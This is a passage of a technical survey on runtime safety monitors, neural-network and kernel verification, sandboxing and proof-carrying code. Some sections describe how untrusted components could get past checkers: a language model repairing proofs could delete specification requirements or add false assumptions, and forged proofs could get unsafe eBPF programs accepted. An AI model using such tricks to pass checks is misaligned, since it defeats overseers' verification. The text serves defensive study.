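They also prove that a guarantee covering every generator requires certifying the set. A generator that knows the true state could choose an unsafe action whenever the set contained one, so the worst-case probability of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. The monitor may use the component's suggestions to make the set smaller, but skipping the check when the component reports high confidence would invalidate the guarantee, since a bad component could always report high confidence.

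### States that look the same

Even a well-designed monitor can't distinguish states that produce the same sensor readings. Suppose a certain acceleration is safe on a dry road and unsafe on black ice. Let ᾱ be the probability that the monitor's set contains an unsafe action on ice, and β the probability that it refuses this acceleration on a dry road. Let δ measure how different the readings are in the two cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. Wan and colleagues prove that

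ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

The monitor's decision depends only on the readings and any random choice it makes, so its probability of allowing the acceleration differs by at most δ between ice and dry road. That probability is at most ᾱ on ice and is 1 − β on a dry road by definition, so 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ.

If the readings are identical and the engineers accept a 1% risk on ice, the monitor must refuse the acceleration at least 99% of the time on dry roads. With a sensor that achieves δ = 0.3, it must refuse at least 69% of the time. Replacing the controller can't improve this trade-off, because the limit comes from the information available to the monitor.

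The system can still operate safely. Engineers might rule out ice by heating the track, or the monitor might allow only actions that are safe on both surfaces. If no action is safe on both, the fallback takes over.

### A wrong model of the brakes

Wan and colleagues count model errors towards η in their bound but leave the calculation of η to others. This is a large omission, because a wrong model can make the guarantee worthless whichever controller is in use.

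Worn brakes might slow the car by only 4 m/s², as on the wet road. At 20 m/s, the shortest distance at which the monitor can safely permit any command would then rise from 43.2 to 53.5 metres. The verified limit would be too short, even though its proof is correct.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to check at run time whether the real system still fits the verified model. Its example is a water tank with a maximum level m. The controller chooses a flow, positive for filling and negative for draining, and runs again after at most ε seconds. It may choose any flow between −1 litre per second and (m − x)/ε, where x is the current level. With 9.5 litres in a 10-litre tank and a one-second interval, the highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second.

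ModelPlex produces several monitors from the same model. The controller monitor checks the chosen flow against this limit before the valve moves. The model monitor compares the next measured level with the prediction, x + ft, where t is the time since the last decision. If the controller chose 0.4 litres per second, the level should be 9.9 litres a second later. A reading of 10.1 would reveal a fault, but the tank would already have overflowed.

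The prediction monitor is meant to prevent this by assuming that the real system may differ from the model by a limited amount. If the true inflow could exceed the chosen one by 0.2 litres per second, the highest safe choice is 0.3, so this monitor would have rejected 0.4. Mitsch and Platzer stress that the deviation needs a limit, because no monitor could guarantee safety if the real system could behave in any way between measurements.

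A theorem prover generates the checks. It tries to prove that the model could have produced the observed change from one state to the next. It can't prove this for every possible pair of states, and the conditions it can't prove become the checks that the monitor runs on real measurements. These checks run quickly because they are ordinary arithmetic. Mitsch and Platzer applied the method to models of cruise control, European train control and a ground robot, among others.

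*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) explains why a bad command is easier to deal with than a bad model. The monitor can replace a bad command before it has any physical effect, but it can detect a deviation from the model only through its physical effects, so the fallback can act only from the state that the deviation has produced.

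The worn brakes are hard to detect early because the car's movements fit the model while it drives at a steady speed or brakes gently. The weakness appears only when the car needs more than 4 m/s² of braking. If that first happens at the last safe moment, the model monitor may detect the fault within a tenth of a second, but the car will still need 25% more road than it has. Engineers would have to assume weaker brakes from the start or have the car test its brakes while it still has plenty of room.

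### RSimplex and physical faults

The original Simplex architecture assumes that the fallback's model of the machine stays accurate. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends the architecture to cases where the machine is damaged and the main controller may also be faulty.

RSimplex continuously compares the machine's movement with what the model predicts for the commands the machine has received, and estimates the part the model doesn't explain. The fallback takes over if this estimate exceeds what is possible for an undamaged machine, or if the machine is about to leave its safe region. The fallback uses an estimate of the unexplained effect to correct its commands, unlike the car's fixed braking routine. This keeps the damaged machine within a proven distance of the path an ideal machine would follow. The designers shrink the safe region by that distance, so the machine stays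 within its limits despite the remaining error.

Wang and colleagues prove that the accuracy of the monitor's estimate doesn't depend on the main controller's commands. In one simulation, they gave a pendulum cart random commands and then sharply increased its friction. The monitor detected the change almost immediately. In 5,000 simulations of an aircraft's pitching motion, with faults at different times, the monitor detected 99.9% of the faults within 0.2 seconds. So replacing the main controller shouldn't make this kind of detection less reliable.

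RSimplex's guarantee requires designers to know in advance how large the effect of any fault could be. Its proof also assumes that the sensors and actuators, such as motors and brakes, don't fail. RSimplex describes a fault as an extra effect that depends on the machine's state and the time, which suits increased friction. Worn brakes probably fall outside the guarantee, because their effect depends on how much braking the controller commands.

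### Can a better component exploit errors in the model?

Suppose the car with worn brakes has a cautious controller that always slows down early. It might drive for years without an accident or any intervention from the monitor. A new controller saves time by approaching the wall at full speed until the monitor intervenes at 43.2 metres, and the car crashes on the first trip. Only the controller has changed, but in Wan and colleagues' terms the guarantee was already invalid before the change, because η has to hold for every controller and the old one had only avoided the situations where the model was wrong.

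Training can push a controller towards such situations without any intent to cause harm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a safety filter can still reach the best policy that the safety constraints allow. This is good for performance, but if driving close to the limit earns more reward, the best policy will do that often, including where the limit is wrong.

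A more capable component could also be safer, for example if it noticed that the brakes were weak and slowed down. Few experiments seem to have directly tested which effect is stronger. The mathematics shows only that a good record with the old component is poor evidence about the new one.

The evidence is clearer for a related problem, in which a new controller changes how the people around it behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that predicts where pedestrians will walk. Engineers record how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and choose a safety radius that covers, say, 95% of cases. If a new controller accelerates harder, pedestrians may react differently, and the old radius may cover fewer cases. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an endogenous distribution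 shift, because a change in the system's own controller causes it.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues restore the guarantee by enlarging the radius in proportion to the change in the car's commands. Suppose the measured radius is 1.2 metres, and changing the commands by up to 0.1 m/s² can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.2 metres. The new controller then needs a radius of 1.4 metres until engineers have measured again. A change ten times as large would need a radius of 3.2 metres, which might make a narrow street impassable. By their formula, each new measurement takes more than 900 runs with the current controller to cover 95% of cases with 99% confidence.

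This method therefore permits only gradual changes, unlike the free replacement that Wan and colleagues describe, and it still requires knowing how strongly pedestrians can react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar correction for control barrier functions, the kind of filter that adjusted the car's acceleration. Some alternatives adapt continuously, but *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one of them guarantees only a long-run average error rate. That could still allow a series of failures just after an update.

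Filters that learn from experience have a similar difficulty, because a new policy may stop visiting the dangerous situations that the filter needs to learn from. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter that keeps training on stored examples of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations from earlier policies. This helps the filter retain what it learned from those situations, but the stored examples can't cover situations that no earlier policy reached.

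## How can a proof be renewed after a component changes?

Engineers can retrain the rover's network without a new proof because the safety argument doesn't depend on it. But some designs put a learned component inside the safety core. Synergistic Simplex relies on a neural network's estimate of the lanes, and other systems use a neural network as the barrier function h, which defines the safe set. Retraining such a network changes a component that the proof covers, so the old proof no longer applies as it stands.

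### Verifying a neural network

Most verifiers handle networks of ReLU neurons. Each neuron calculates a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is either active and outputs z, or inactive and outputs zero. The verifier tries to prove that every input in some region gives an acceptable output. For an image classifier, the region might contain every image whose pixels differ only slightly from a given photo's, and an output is acceptable if the label stays the same.

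Take a tiny network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose that y must never exceed 1.5. Neither neuron can output more than 1, so adding the bounds gives y ≤ 2. This bound is too loose because the two neurons are never active together, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second neuron outputs zero and y is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron outputs zero and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which completes the proof.

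Larger networks need more splits, and the record of them forms a tree of cases. A network with n neurons could in principle need 2^n cases, or about 10^90 for 300 neurons. Good verifiers usually need far fewer cases because they choose their splits carefully, but verifying one property of one small network can still take minutes or hours.

### Reusing the old cases

IVAN, the tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), reuses the old case tree when the weights change. Suppose an update turns the tiny network into y = 1.1 max(0, x) + 0.9 max(0, −x). A verifier starting from scratch would bound the whole range, get an upper bound of 2 again, split the range, and then bound both halves. IVAN goes straight to the two halves and finds that y is at most 1.1 in one and 0.9 in the other.

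This is sound because the cases depend only on which neurons are active, so they cover every possibility whatever the weights are. IVAN recalculates the bound for each case with the new weights and splits a case further if its bound is too loose. A badly chosen tree wastes time but can't produce a false proof. IVAN also removes splits that helped little the first time. In Ugare and colleagues' small example, this cuts the number of bounds to calculate from nine to three.

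If only the last layer changes, a formula gives a size of change that the old tree is certain to survive. Let m be the margin by which the old proof succeeded, η the largest possible signal entering the last layer, and c the size of the weights that the property puts on the outputs. The old cases still prove the property if the change in the layer's weights is no larger than

m / (c × η)

With a margin of 0.5, a largest signal of 10 and c = 1, the weights could change by up to 0.05. Sizes here are square roots of sums of squares, so the 0.05 limits the combined change across all the weights in the layer.

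IVAN's main tests used networks with 300 to 9,508 neurons and rounded their weights to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network run faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as verifying the rounded network from scratch for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Coarser rounding reduced the speed-up. For example, it fell from 4.4 times with 16 bits to 2.0 times with 8 bits on one digit classifier. The speed-up was largest on hard problems, and in the best case verification time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

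A later tool, Olive, uses the old tree to estimate which cases are most likely to contain a violation and checks those first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, tested it on 1,445 problems with 15 altered networks. Olive was often much faster than IVAN when the new network broke the property, because the check can end as soon as one violation is found. When the property held, the two tools were about equally fast, because a proof has to cover every case regardless of order.

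Zhang and colleagues also measured how much change the method tolerates, by setting a growing share of a network's weights to zero. These are the average speeds for an image classifier with 4,582 neurons, where 1 is the speed of starting afresh:

| Weights removed | IVAN | Olive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.70 | 2.95 |
| 1% | 1.73 | 2.86 |
| 3% | 1.69 | 2.71 |
| 7% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 12% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

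At 7%, reusing the old proof took about 14 times as long as discarding it. Reuse also lost its advantage on a deeper network, although it still helped two small digit classifiers at 12%. An engineer who doesn't know how similar two networks are could run both methods in parallel and stop when either finishes, which at worst doubles the amount of computation.

These experiments compressed networks instead of training them on new data. Ordinary retraining can change every weight a little, and it isn't clear from the results whether those changes would stay within the limit.

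Other tools store templates, which are ranges of values at a middle layer that have already been proved to lead to an acceptable output. If a new problem's values at that layer fall inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* on up to 750,000 problems per network. The existing way of using templates ranged from 1.9 times as fast as ordinary verification to 14% slower. A template has to be wide to cover many problems, but a wide one leaves many neurons undecided between active and inactive, and the bounds after it may then be too loose to prove anything. Das and colleagues therefore try each template on 200 sample problems first and drop it if it wouldn't save time, which made verification 1.13 times as fast on average as the existing method.

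Their tests kept the network fixed and varied the problem, but the idea could also help organise retraining. A template depends only on the layers after it, so if engineers retrain only the earlier layers, the template remains valid and they just have to prove that the new values still fall inside it. If the later layers change, they have to prove the template again.

In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) record combinations of active and inactive neurons that can't occur in a violation. Reusing these records made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but they carry over only to narrower questions about the same network. Changing the weights can allow a combination that was previously ruled out.

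### Keeping the update within a proven range

Engineers can also do the proof once for a whole range of weights and then keep every update within that range. In the tiny network, y stays at or below 1.5 as long as neither output weight exceeds 1.5, so updates within that limit need no new proof. If an update would raise a weight to 1.7, the system sets it to 1.5 instead.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and Sosnin (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate such ranges for real networks, and their guarantee holds whatever data or training method produces the update. Each range is in effect a safe set for weights instead of physical states. They report that the method prevented networks from forgetting earlier tasks at least as well as methods without a guarantee. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, where several actions may be safe in the same state. It uses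 quick interval bounds like those in the example. These bounds become looser with each layer, so deeper networks get a smaller certified range. An improvement outside the range can't be used until it has a new proof.

If the new network is supposed to behave much like the old one, engineers can instead prove that their outputs differ by at most a certain amount. *Revisiting Differential Verification* develops this approach for pruned and retrained networks. If the old output was always at least 0.5 inside the safety limit and the new output differs by at most 0.2, the new output is always at least 0.3 inside. This helps less when the network was retrained to change its behaviour.

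The proofs available for language models establish much less. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a declared size or form, which a customer can check without access to the weights. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the proof took about six minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check. It covers only the change in the weights, not the model's behavior. Multiplying the size of the update by the network's greatest sensitivity gives a limit on the change in output, but that limit can be far too pessimistic. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* advises against making a language model the trusted core of a system, partly because formal verification scales badly to large models.

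### Checking a certificate during operation

A neural barrier function must satisfy its conditions throughout the safe set, and verifying that in advance means checking many states the machine will never visit. With 100 grid points in each of six dimensions, a simple search would have to check 10^12 points, while a single path through the same space might need only about 100.

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify the function while the machine runs, and only for the states it could reach soon. At each step the monitor does the following:

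1. It calculates every state that the machine could reach within a set time, given the limits of its engines. It needs no information about the controller.
2. If none of these states is unsafe, the machine carries on.
3. If some are unsafe, the monitor finds the part of the safe set's edge that lies between the machine and the danger.
4. It checks the barrier conditions there, one piece at a time. Within each piece the same neurons are active, so the network reduces to a simple linear formula.
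5. If a condition fails, the fallback takes over.

The monitor must check further ahead than the fallback's reaction time. Suppose the fallback needs 5 seconds and the monitor starts a check every 0.1 seconds. A check may take up to 0.1 seconds, and its result must stay valid for another 0.1 seconds, until the next result arrives. Each check must therefore cover 5.2 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, with this allowance, a positive result guarantees that the conditions will hold on the machine's path for the next 5 seconds.

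They tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another. An ordinary verifier needed 50 seconds to prove the smallest barrier function correct and 253 seconds for a larger one. It reached no answer in two hours for a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, but found a 16-layer network faulty in 6 seconds. The runtime monitor detected violations in both of these networks. For the 16-layer network, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead, though elsewhere the paper puts the first detections at about 7 seconds. So a faulty function can be good enough for the states a machine actually visits, and looking further ahead causes more interventions.

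The checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, out of the 100 available. But the proof holds only if every check finishes in time, so the slowest check matters more than the average. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks take longer near the edge of the safe set, where the machine has the least time to spare.

With this method, engineers could install a retrained barrier function immediately. The function in effect becomes an untrusted component, and the guarantee depends on the program that checks the function, the model of the machine and the fallback. A poor function would probably cause frequent interventions.

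### Repairing proofs about ordinary code

Neural-network verifiers are complicated and can contain bugs, so *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) favours verifiers that produce proofs that a separate, reliable program can check. Proofs about conventional software are often checked this way already. Engineers write them in a proof assistant, a program that helps construct each step and accepts only steps that follow from the rules of logic.

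Such proofs break easily because they refer to the details of the code. If a programmer adds a third kind of message to a program that had two, every proof that considered the two kinds separately lacks a case. Each operation must also preserve each invariant, so a program with 100 operations and 30 invariants needs 3,000 small proofs. After one operation is rewritten, at most 30 of them have to be redone if the other proofs rely only on its specification. Adding an invariant requires 100 new proofs. If a new feature breaks an old invariant, engineers have to replace the invariant, prove that all 100 operations preserve the replacement, and recheck whatever relied on the original.

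The effort needed to re-verify seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, follows this pattern. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that local optimisations always took little effort to verify again. A new system call that combined existing ones took a day to design and write and less than a person-week to verify. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but let the kernel create and delete certain access rights while running, which broke invariants throughout the kernel. Verifying it took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Tools have improved since 2009, but the number of lines changed is probably still a poor guide to the effort required.

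Software can repair some proofs automatically. *Proof Repair Across Type Equivalences* (Ringer et al., 2021) covers changes to how a program represents its data, such as replacing unary numbers, which count in single strokes, with binary ones. Each unary number corresponds to exactly one binary number, so the paper's tool can translate a proof about one form into a proof about the other. It then suggests a proof script that engineers can maintain. A change in what the program does has no such correspondence, so somebody has to find a new argument.

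A language model can search for that argument without being trusted. As in Sha's sorter, a monitor checks an untrusted component's output. Here the model is the untrusted component and the proof checker is the monitor. The model can try thousands of times without raising the risk, because a sound checker rejects every wrong proof.

The checker only checks the proof against the theorem it receives. Suppose an update makes BubbleSort return a row of zeros. If the model may also edit the specification, it can delete the requirement that the items stay the same, and the checker will correctly accept a proof that the zeros are in order. The model could also get a proof accepted by adding a false assumption, because anything follows from a contradiction.

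The model must therefore not be able to change the specification or the assumptions while it repairs a proof. They still have to change sometimes, because some updates are meant to change what the program does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes keeping specifications under version control and checking any that a model drafts for consistency, agreement with observed behaviour and a link to the original requirements. Only the check against the original requirements would reliably expose the missing requirement in the sorting example, and only if someone had written that requirement down.

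## How can a small checker admit code nobody has verified?

The owner of a computer often needs much less than a proof that a program does everything it is supposed to do. For example, a browser that runs a game from an unknown website has to establish only that the game can't overwrite the browser's memory, not that the game works. A checker inspects code before it runs and admits it only if it meets fixed rules of this kind.

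As with other forbidden steps, no algorithm can determine in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write outside its memory. McCamant and Morrisett point out in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* that the problem becomes manageable if the checker may reject some safe programs, as long as it never accepts an unsafe one. The checker can then refuse any program that contains an unguarded write, without working out whether the write would ever happen. Programming tools can add the guards automatically, and the guards don't change the results of a program that never writes outside its memory.

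### Confining a program to its own memory

Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993), in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, add such guards to machine code. Each program gets one block of memory for its data and another for its instructions. Suppose the data block is the 16 megabytes from address 0x20000000 to 0x20FFFFFF. (The prefix 0x marks a hexadecimal number, in which each digit stands for four bits.) Every address in the block starts with 20, and the remaining 24 bits give the position within it. If the program tries to write to 0x7FFF1234, two added instructions change the address first:

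1. Keep only the last 24 bits, which gives 0x00FF1234.
2. Set the first two digits to 20, which gives 0x20FF1234.

The write now goes inside the block, and an address already inside stays the same. A faulty program can still ruin its own data, but not other programs' data. The tools could instead add a test that stops the program at an illegal address, which makes bugs easier to find but takes more instructions.

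The guards are useless if the program can skip them. It could put 0x7FFF1234 in a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, and jump straight to the write instruction. Wahbe and colleagues therefore reserve a register for guarded addresses. Only the added instructions may change it, and every write whose address isn't fixed in advance must use it. If the program jumps straight to the write, the register still holds an address inside the block from the last time the guards ran. Computed jumps are restricted in the same way, so they can only lead to the program's own instructions.

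When the program loads, a checker confirms that the guards are in place and that nothing else changes the reserved registers. Users therefore don't have to trust the compiler that added the guards, and a new version of the program only has to pass the checker again. The safety argument is an induction over the program's steps. It requires the instructions to stay unchanged after the check, which they do because the program can write only to its data block. If a program generates new code, as an agent does when it writes its own tools, that code has to pass the checker too.

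The guards slowed Wahbe and colleagues' test programs by about 4% on average. Guarding reads as well raised the slowdown to about 20%, so their standard version lets a program read memory outside its block. The usual alternative is to run each program in a separate process, which the hardware isolates. On one of their machines, a call between two guarded programs took about 1 microsecond, while an exchange between processes took about 205 microseconds.

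### Native Client and RockSalt

The method needs an extra rule on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, because their instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor interprets the remaining bytes as different instructions, which the checker has not examined. McCamant and Morrisett's tool therefore divides the code into 16-byte chunks, and no instruction may cross from one chunk to the next. It also sets the last four bits of every computed jump address to zero, so these jumps can only reach the start of a chunk. With a code block at 0x10000000, a jump to 0x7FFF1234 becomes a jump to 0x10FF1230. Each guard is in the same chunk as the write it protects, so no jump can skip the guard and land on the write.

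The padding made programs about 75% larger on average, and the tool slowed them by 21%. The checker has only about 500 lines, but it relies on a larger program to decode the instructions. McCamant and Morrisett also produced a machine-checked proof that any program the checker approves stays within its memory.

Google used the same approach in Native Client, which let Chrome run machine code from websites. In *Native Client*, Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) combine the checker with a trusted runtime that handles all contact with the rest of the system. The chunks are 32 bytes long. According to the Google patent *Method for validating an untrusted native code module* (Chen, Harren and colleagues, 2015), the checker ensures that the code contains no forbidden instructions, that instructions line up with the chunk boundaries, and that jumps have valid targets. The sandbox slows code on ARM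 processors by about 10%, according to Chromium's documentation. A later version of Native Client also ran its compiler inside the sandbox.

Even a short checker can have bugs, especially when it has to handle an instruction set as complicated as x86. Native Client's original checker had about 600 lines of C, including handwritten code for decoding x86 instructions. Google held a contest to find bugs in it, and the participants found some.

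In *RockSalt*, Morrisett, Tan and colleagues wrote a replacement for Google's checker and verified it with the proof assistant Coq. They describe the legal instructions as patterns and automatically generate lookup tables from them. The program that uses the tables has just 80 lines. *Verified Software Based Fault Isolation*, a presentation of the work, reports that RockSalt checked the compiled form of 200,000 lines of C in 0.2 seconds, while Google's checker took 0.9 seconds.

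The theorem is that if RockSalt accepts a program, and the program is loaded in a suitable context, then the program stays in its sandbox. The proof covers the tables and an ML version of the checker, which the team translated into C by hand. It also depends on a model of how x86 instructions behave. *SaltShaker*, a tool from the University of Washington's uwplse group, compared this model with another description of the same processor for over 15,000 instruction variants and found seven errors, which the developers then fixed. An error in the model doesn't necessarily let a program escape the sandbox, but the proof applies to the real processor only to the extent that the model is accurate.

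The processor can also undermine the sandbox in ways that such a model leaves out. Spectre attacks extract data from instructions that a processor runs ahead of time and then cancels. Taram, Rudek and colleagues list them among the method's weaknesses and propose adding hardware support for sandboxes.

### WebAssembly

Google later dropped Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a portable code format that all major browsers run. WebAssembly avoids the jump problem by having no instruction that jumps to an arbitrary address. A branch can only leave or repeat a block of code that contains it. When a program computes the number of the function to call, the browser looks up that number in a table and checks that the function has the expected type.

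Before running a WebAssembly module, the browser checks its types in a single pass. Instructions take their inputs from a stack and put their results back on it, and the checker tracks the types of these values without calculating the values. For example, the instruction that adds 32-bit integers is allowed only if the top two items on the stack are 32-bit integers, and it replaces them with one. If two branches lead to the same point, they must leave the same types on the stack.

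Type checking doesn't show that memory addresses are in range, so the browser keeps them in range while the program runs. It either compares each address with the size of the module's memory or reserves so much address space that no address the module can form lies outside it. Together, type checking and this memory protection keep the module within its own memory and limit its outside calls to functions the browser has provided.

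The core of WebAssembly's type-checking algorithm fits on a few pages of pseudocode. But the browser then compiles the module into machine code, and a compiler error could remove the protection. The compiler is therefore usually part of the trusted computing base, and it is much larger than the checker. Native Client checks the final machine code, so its compiler can be wrong without endangering the browser.

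### Programs that come with a proof

Guards at run time cost something even when every write would have been safe anyway. In 1996, Necula and Lee, in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the supplier of a program should prove that it needs no guards. They call this proof-carrying code, and it works in four steps:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, such as which memory a program may use.
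2. The supplier writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's checker works out from the program's actual instructions what has to be proved.
4. The checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly that, and the program then runs without guards.

Suppose a program adds up a list of 100 numbers using a counter i that starts at 0. The proof could use the invariant that i is between 0 and 100 at the start of each pass through the loop. The loop reads item i only if i is less than 100, so every read is within the list. Finding the right invariant can be difficult, but checking that each step preserves it is routine.

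If someone alters the program on the way to the owner, the checker derives a new statement to be proved. Either the old proof no longer fits and the checker rejects the program, or the proof still fits and the altered program also obeys the policy. So the owner doesn't need to trust the supplier or the tools that found the proof. A digital signature would show who supplied the program, but not whether it is safe. The owner must still trust the policy, the code that works out what must be proved, and the proof checker.

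### The eBPF verifier in Linux

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a checker that tries to find the safety argument on its own. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel to filter network traffic or monitor performance. An error in one could crash the machine or let an attacker take it over. The checker, called the eBPF verifier, therefore admits a program only if it can show that the program uses memory safely and always finishes.

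The verifier follows the paths through the program and records the range of values each register could hold. If the program tests whether a non-negative number i is less than 100, then i is between 0 and 99 on the path where the test succeeds, and reading item i of a 100-item list is safe there. To save time, the verifier stops following a path when it reaches a situation that an earlier check covered.

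The verifier mostly tracks each register separately, so it loses relationships between them. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up n bytes, and the second starts at position n and may use the remaining 800 − n, so it can never go past byte 800. But the verifier calculates only that the second record's starting position and length are each between 0 and 800. It rejects the program because, by that calculation, the record could end at byte 1,600.

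Programmers spend a lot of effort working around such rejections. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* examined 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to get programs past the verifier. In 27 of them, developers split or otherwise restructured a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits.

As with proof repair, language models can do some of this work without being trusted. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) presents a tool that locates where a program lost the information the verifier needed. A model repaired 38 of 75 rejected programs in one attempt with the tool, compared with 22 without it.

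The eBPF verifier is large. Its main source file has more than 20,000 lines, and *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes frequent changes in every kernel release. The trusted computing base also includes the kernel functions that accepted programs call and the compiler that turns those programs into machine code.

### Defects in the eBPF system

*eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,766 defects from 2016 to 2025. Of these, 520 (19%) were in the verifier, 222 were in the compiler, and 1,851 (two-thirds) were in the runtime, which includes the functions and data structures that admitted programs use. Only 197 of the records came from the public vulnerability database, so counts based on that database alone would miss most of the defects.

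The figure of 520 isn't a count of ways to get a dangerous program accepted, because the collection includes memory leaks and crashes, and Chen and colleagues classified the defects partly by automatic methods. They also examined a sample of 642 defects by hand and found 114 in the verifier. Of those, 30 involved wrong ranges or similar errors about numbers, 29 involved pointers and types, and 21 involved combining or skipping paths. The rest were wrong descriptions of kernel functions and ordinary programming mistakes.

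A supplier who can try many variants of a program may eventually find one that the checker wrongly accepts, like the planner that kept submitting new proposals to an unreliable monitor.

### Verifying and testing the verifier

Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues spent four years using automated proofs to check how the verifier calculates ranges. For each operation, such as addition, they have to show that the calculated range contains every possible result. This is easy to get wrong because computer arithmetic wraps around. For example, 8-bit numbers go from 0 to 255. Adding a number between 200 and 250 to one between 10 and 20 can give 210, but 250 + 20 wraps around from 270 to 14, so a range that started at 210 would miss some possible results.

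They found that some of the verifier's operations gave wrong ranges, which a later step corrected. A programmer who reused one of these operations without that step would introduce a bug. In Chen and colleagues' sample, only about a quarter of the verifier's defects were errors about numbers, so even a perfect proof of the range calculations would leave most of the defects in place.

Testing covers more of the system but less thoroughly. The verifier rejects most randomly generated programs, so random testing shows little about what happens after a program is admitted. Some tools therefore generate programs that are more likely to pass. Chen and colleagues ran Syzkaller, a widely used kernel-testing tool, on one Linux version for 72 hours. It reached code in the verifier, compiler and runtime, but the programs it generated varied little, and the defects it found were concentrated in a small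 part of the runtime.

Sun and Su, in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, accept that the verifier will have bugs and aim to keep programs safe anyway. Their method checks each program against the verifier's estimates while it runs. If the verifier has calculated that i is at most 99 but i is actually 120, the check would catch the mistake before the program could use that value. ModelPlex does something similar for machines by comparing measurements with a verified model.

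### Proofs from outside the kernel

Sun also worked on a system that brings proof-carrying code to eBPF, presented at the SOSP conference in 2025. In Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the Linux developers, the kernel's verifier works as before until it is about to reject a program. It then generates a formula expressing that the program can reach this point and break the safety rule. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula can never be true, and the kernel checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the main step of the proof is showing that n + (800 − n) = 800.

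Solvers of this kind have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the proof checker has about 5,000. It checks in one pass that each step of the proof correctly applies one of 50 rules. The largest test proofs, at 8.4 megabytes, took about three seconds. With this help, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. Sun later explained that the 512 came from a collection of 1,588 files, after removing those that the verifier analysed in the same way.

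Sun argues that the proof checker is easier to maintain than the verifier because its rules are independent, so developers can add one without understanding the others. This does reduce the work, but a single wrong rule is enough to let a false proof through. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to formalise the checker. Some rules were mathematically wrong, and for some steps the checker accepted the supplier's conclusion without checking it. The team showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted, so the checker had made the kernel less secure while helping it accept more programs.

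The replacement checker, Keel, is verified in the proof assistant Lean. The verification establishes that Keel accepts a proof only if the formula is impossible to satisfy, makes no memory errors, and has a running time that grows at most in proportion to the size of the input. Developers can add a new algebraic rule by proving only that rule correct. On 1,891 test proofs, Keel accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs the old one had rejected, and was 1.3 times as fast overall.

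Keel still relies on the eBPF verifier to write the correct formula, and on the C compiler and assumptions about how the kernel behaves. If the verifier wrongly concludes that a program is safe, it accepts the program without a proof. Using proofs only to admit programs the verifier would otherwise reject makes the verifier more precise but leaves it in the trusted computing base.

Other projects would move most of the reasoning out of the kernel. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) has programmers annotate their code, then checks the resulting proofs with a lightweight checker. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) generates the proofs automatically. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes that the supplier provide an invariant for each loop. The kernel would check that the invariant holds when the loop starts, that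 each pass preserves it, and that it guarantees every memory access is safe. Fink's prototype handles only some eBPF programs so far, and the kernel and the supplier would need a shared safety policy that keeps up with changes to Linux.

### Misusing permitted calls

A program confined to its own memory usually has to call other software for some tasks. Wahbe and colleagues note that a program allowed to call the operating system could close or delete files that other programs need, so they route such calls through trusted code that checks whether each one is safe.

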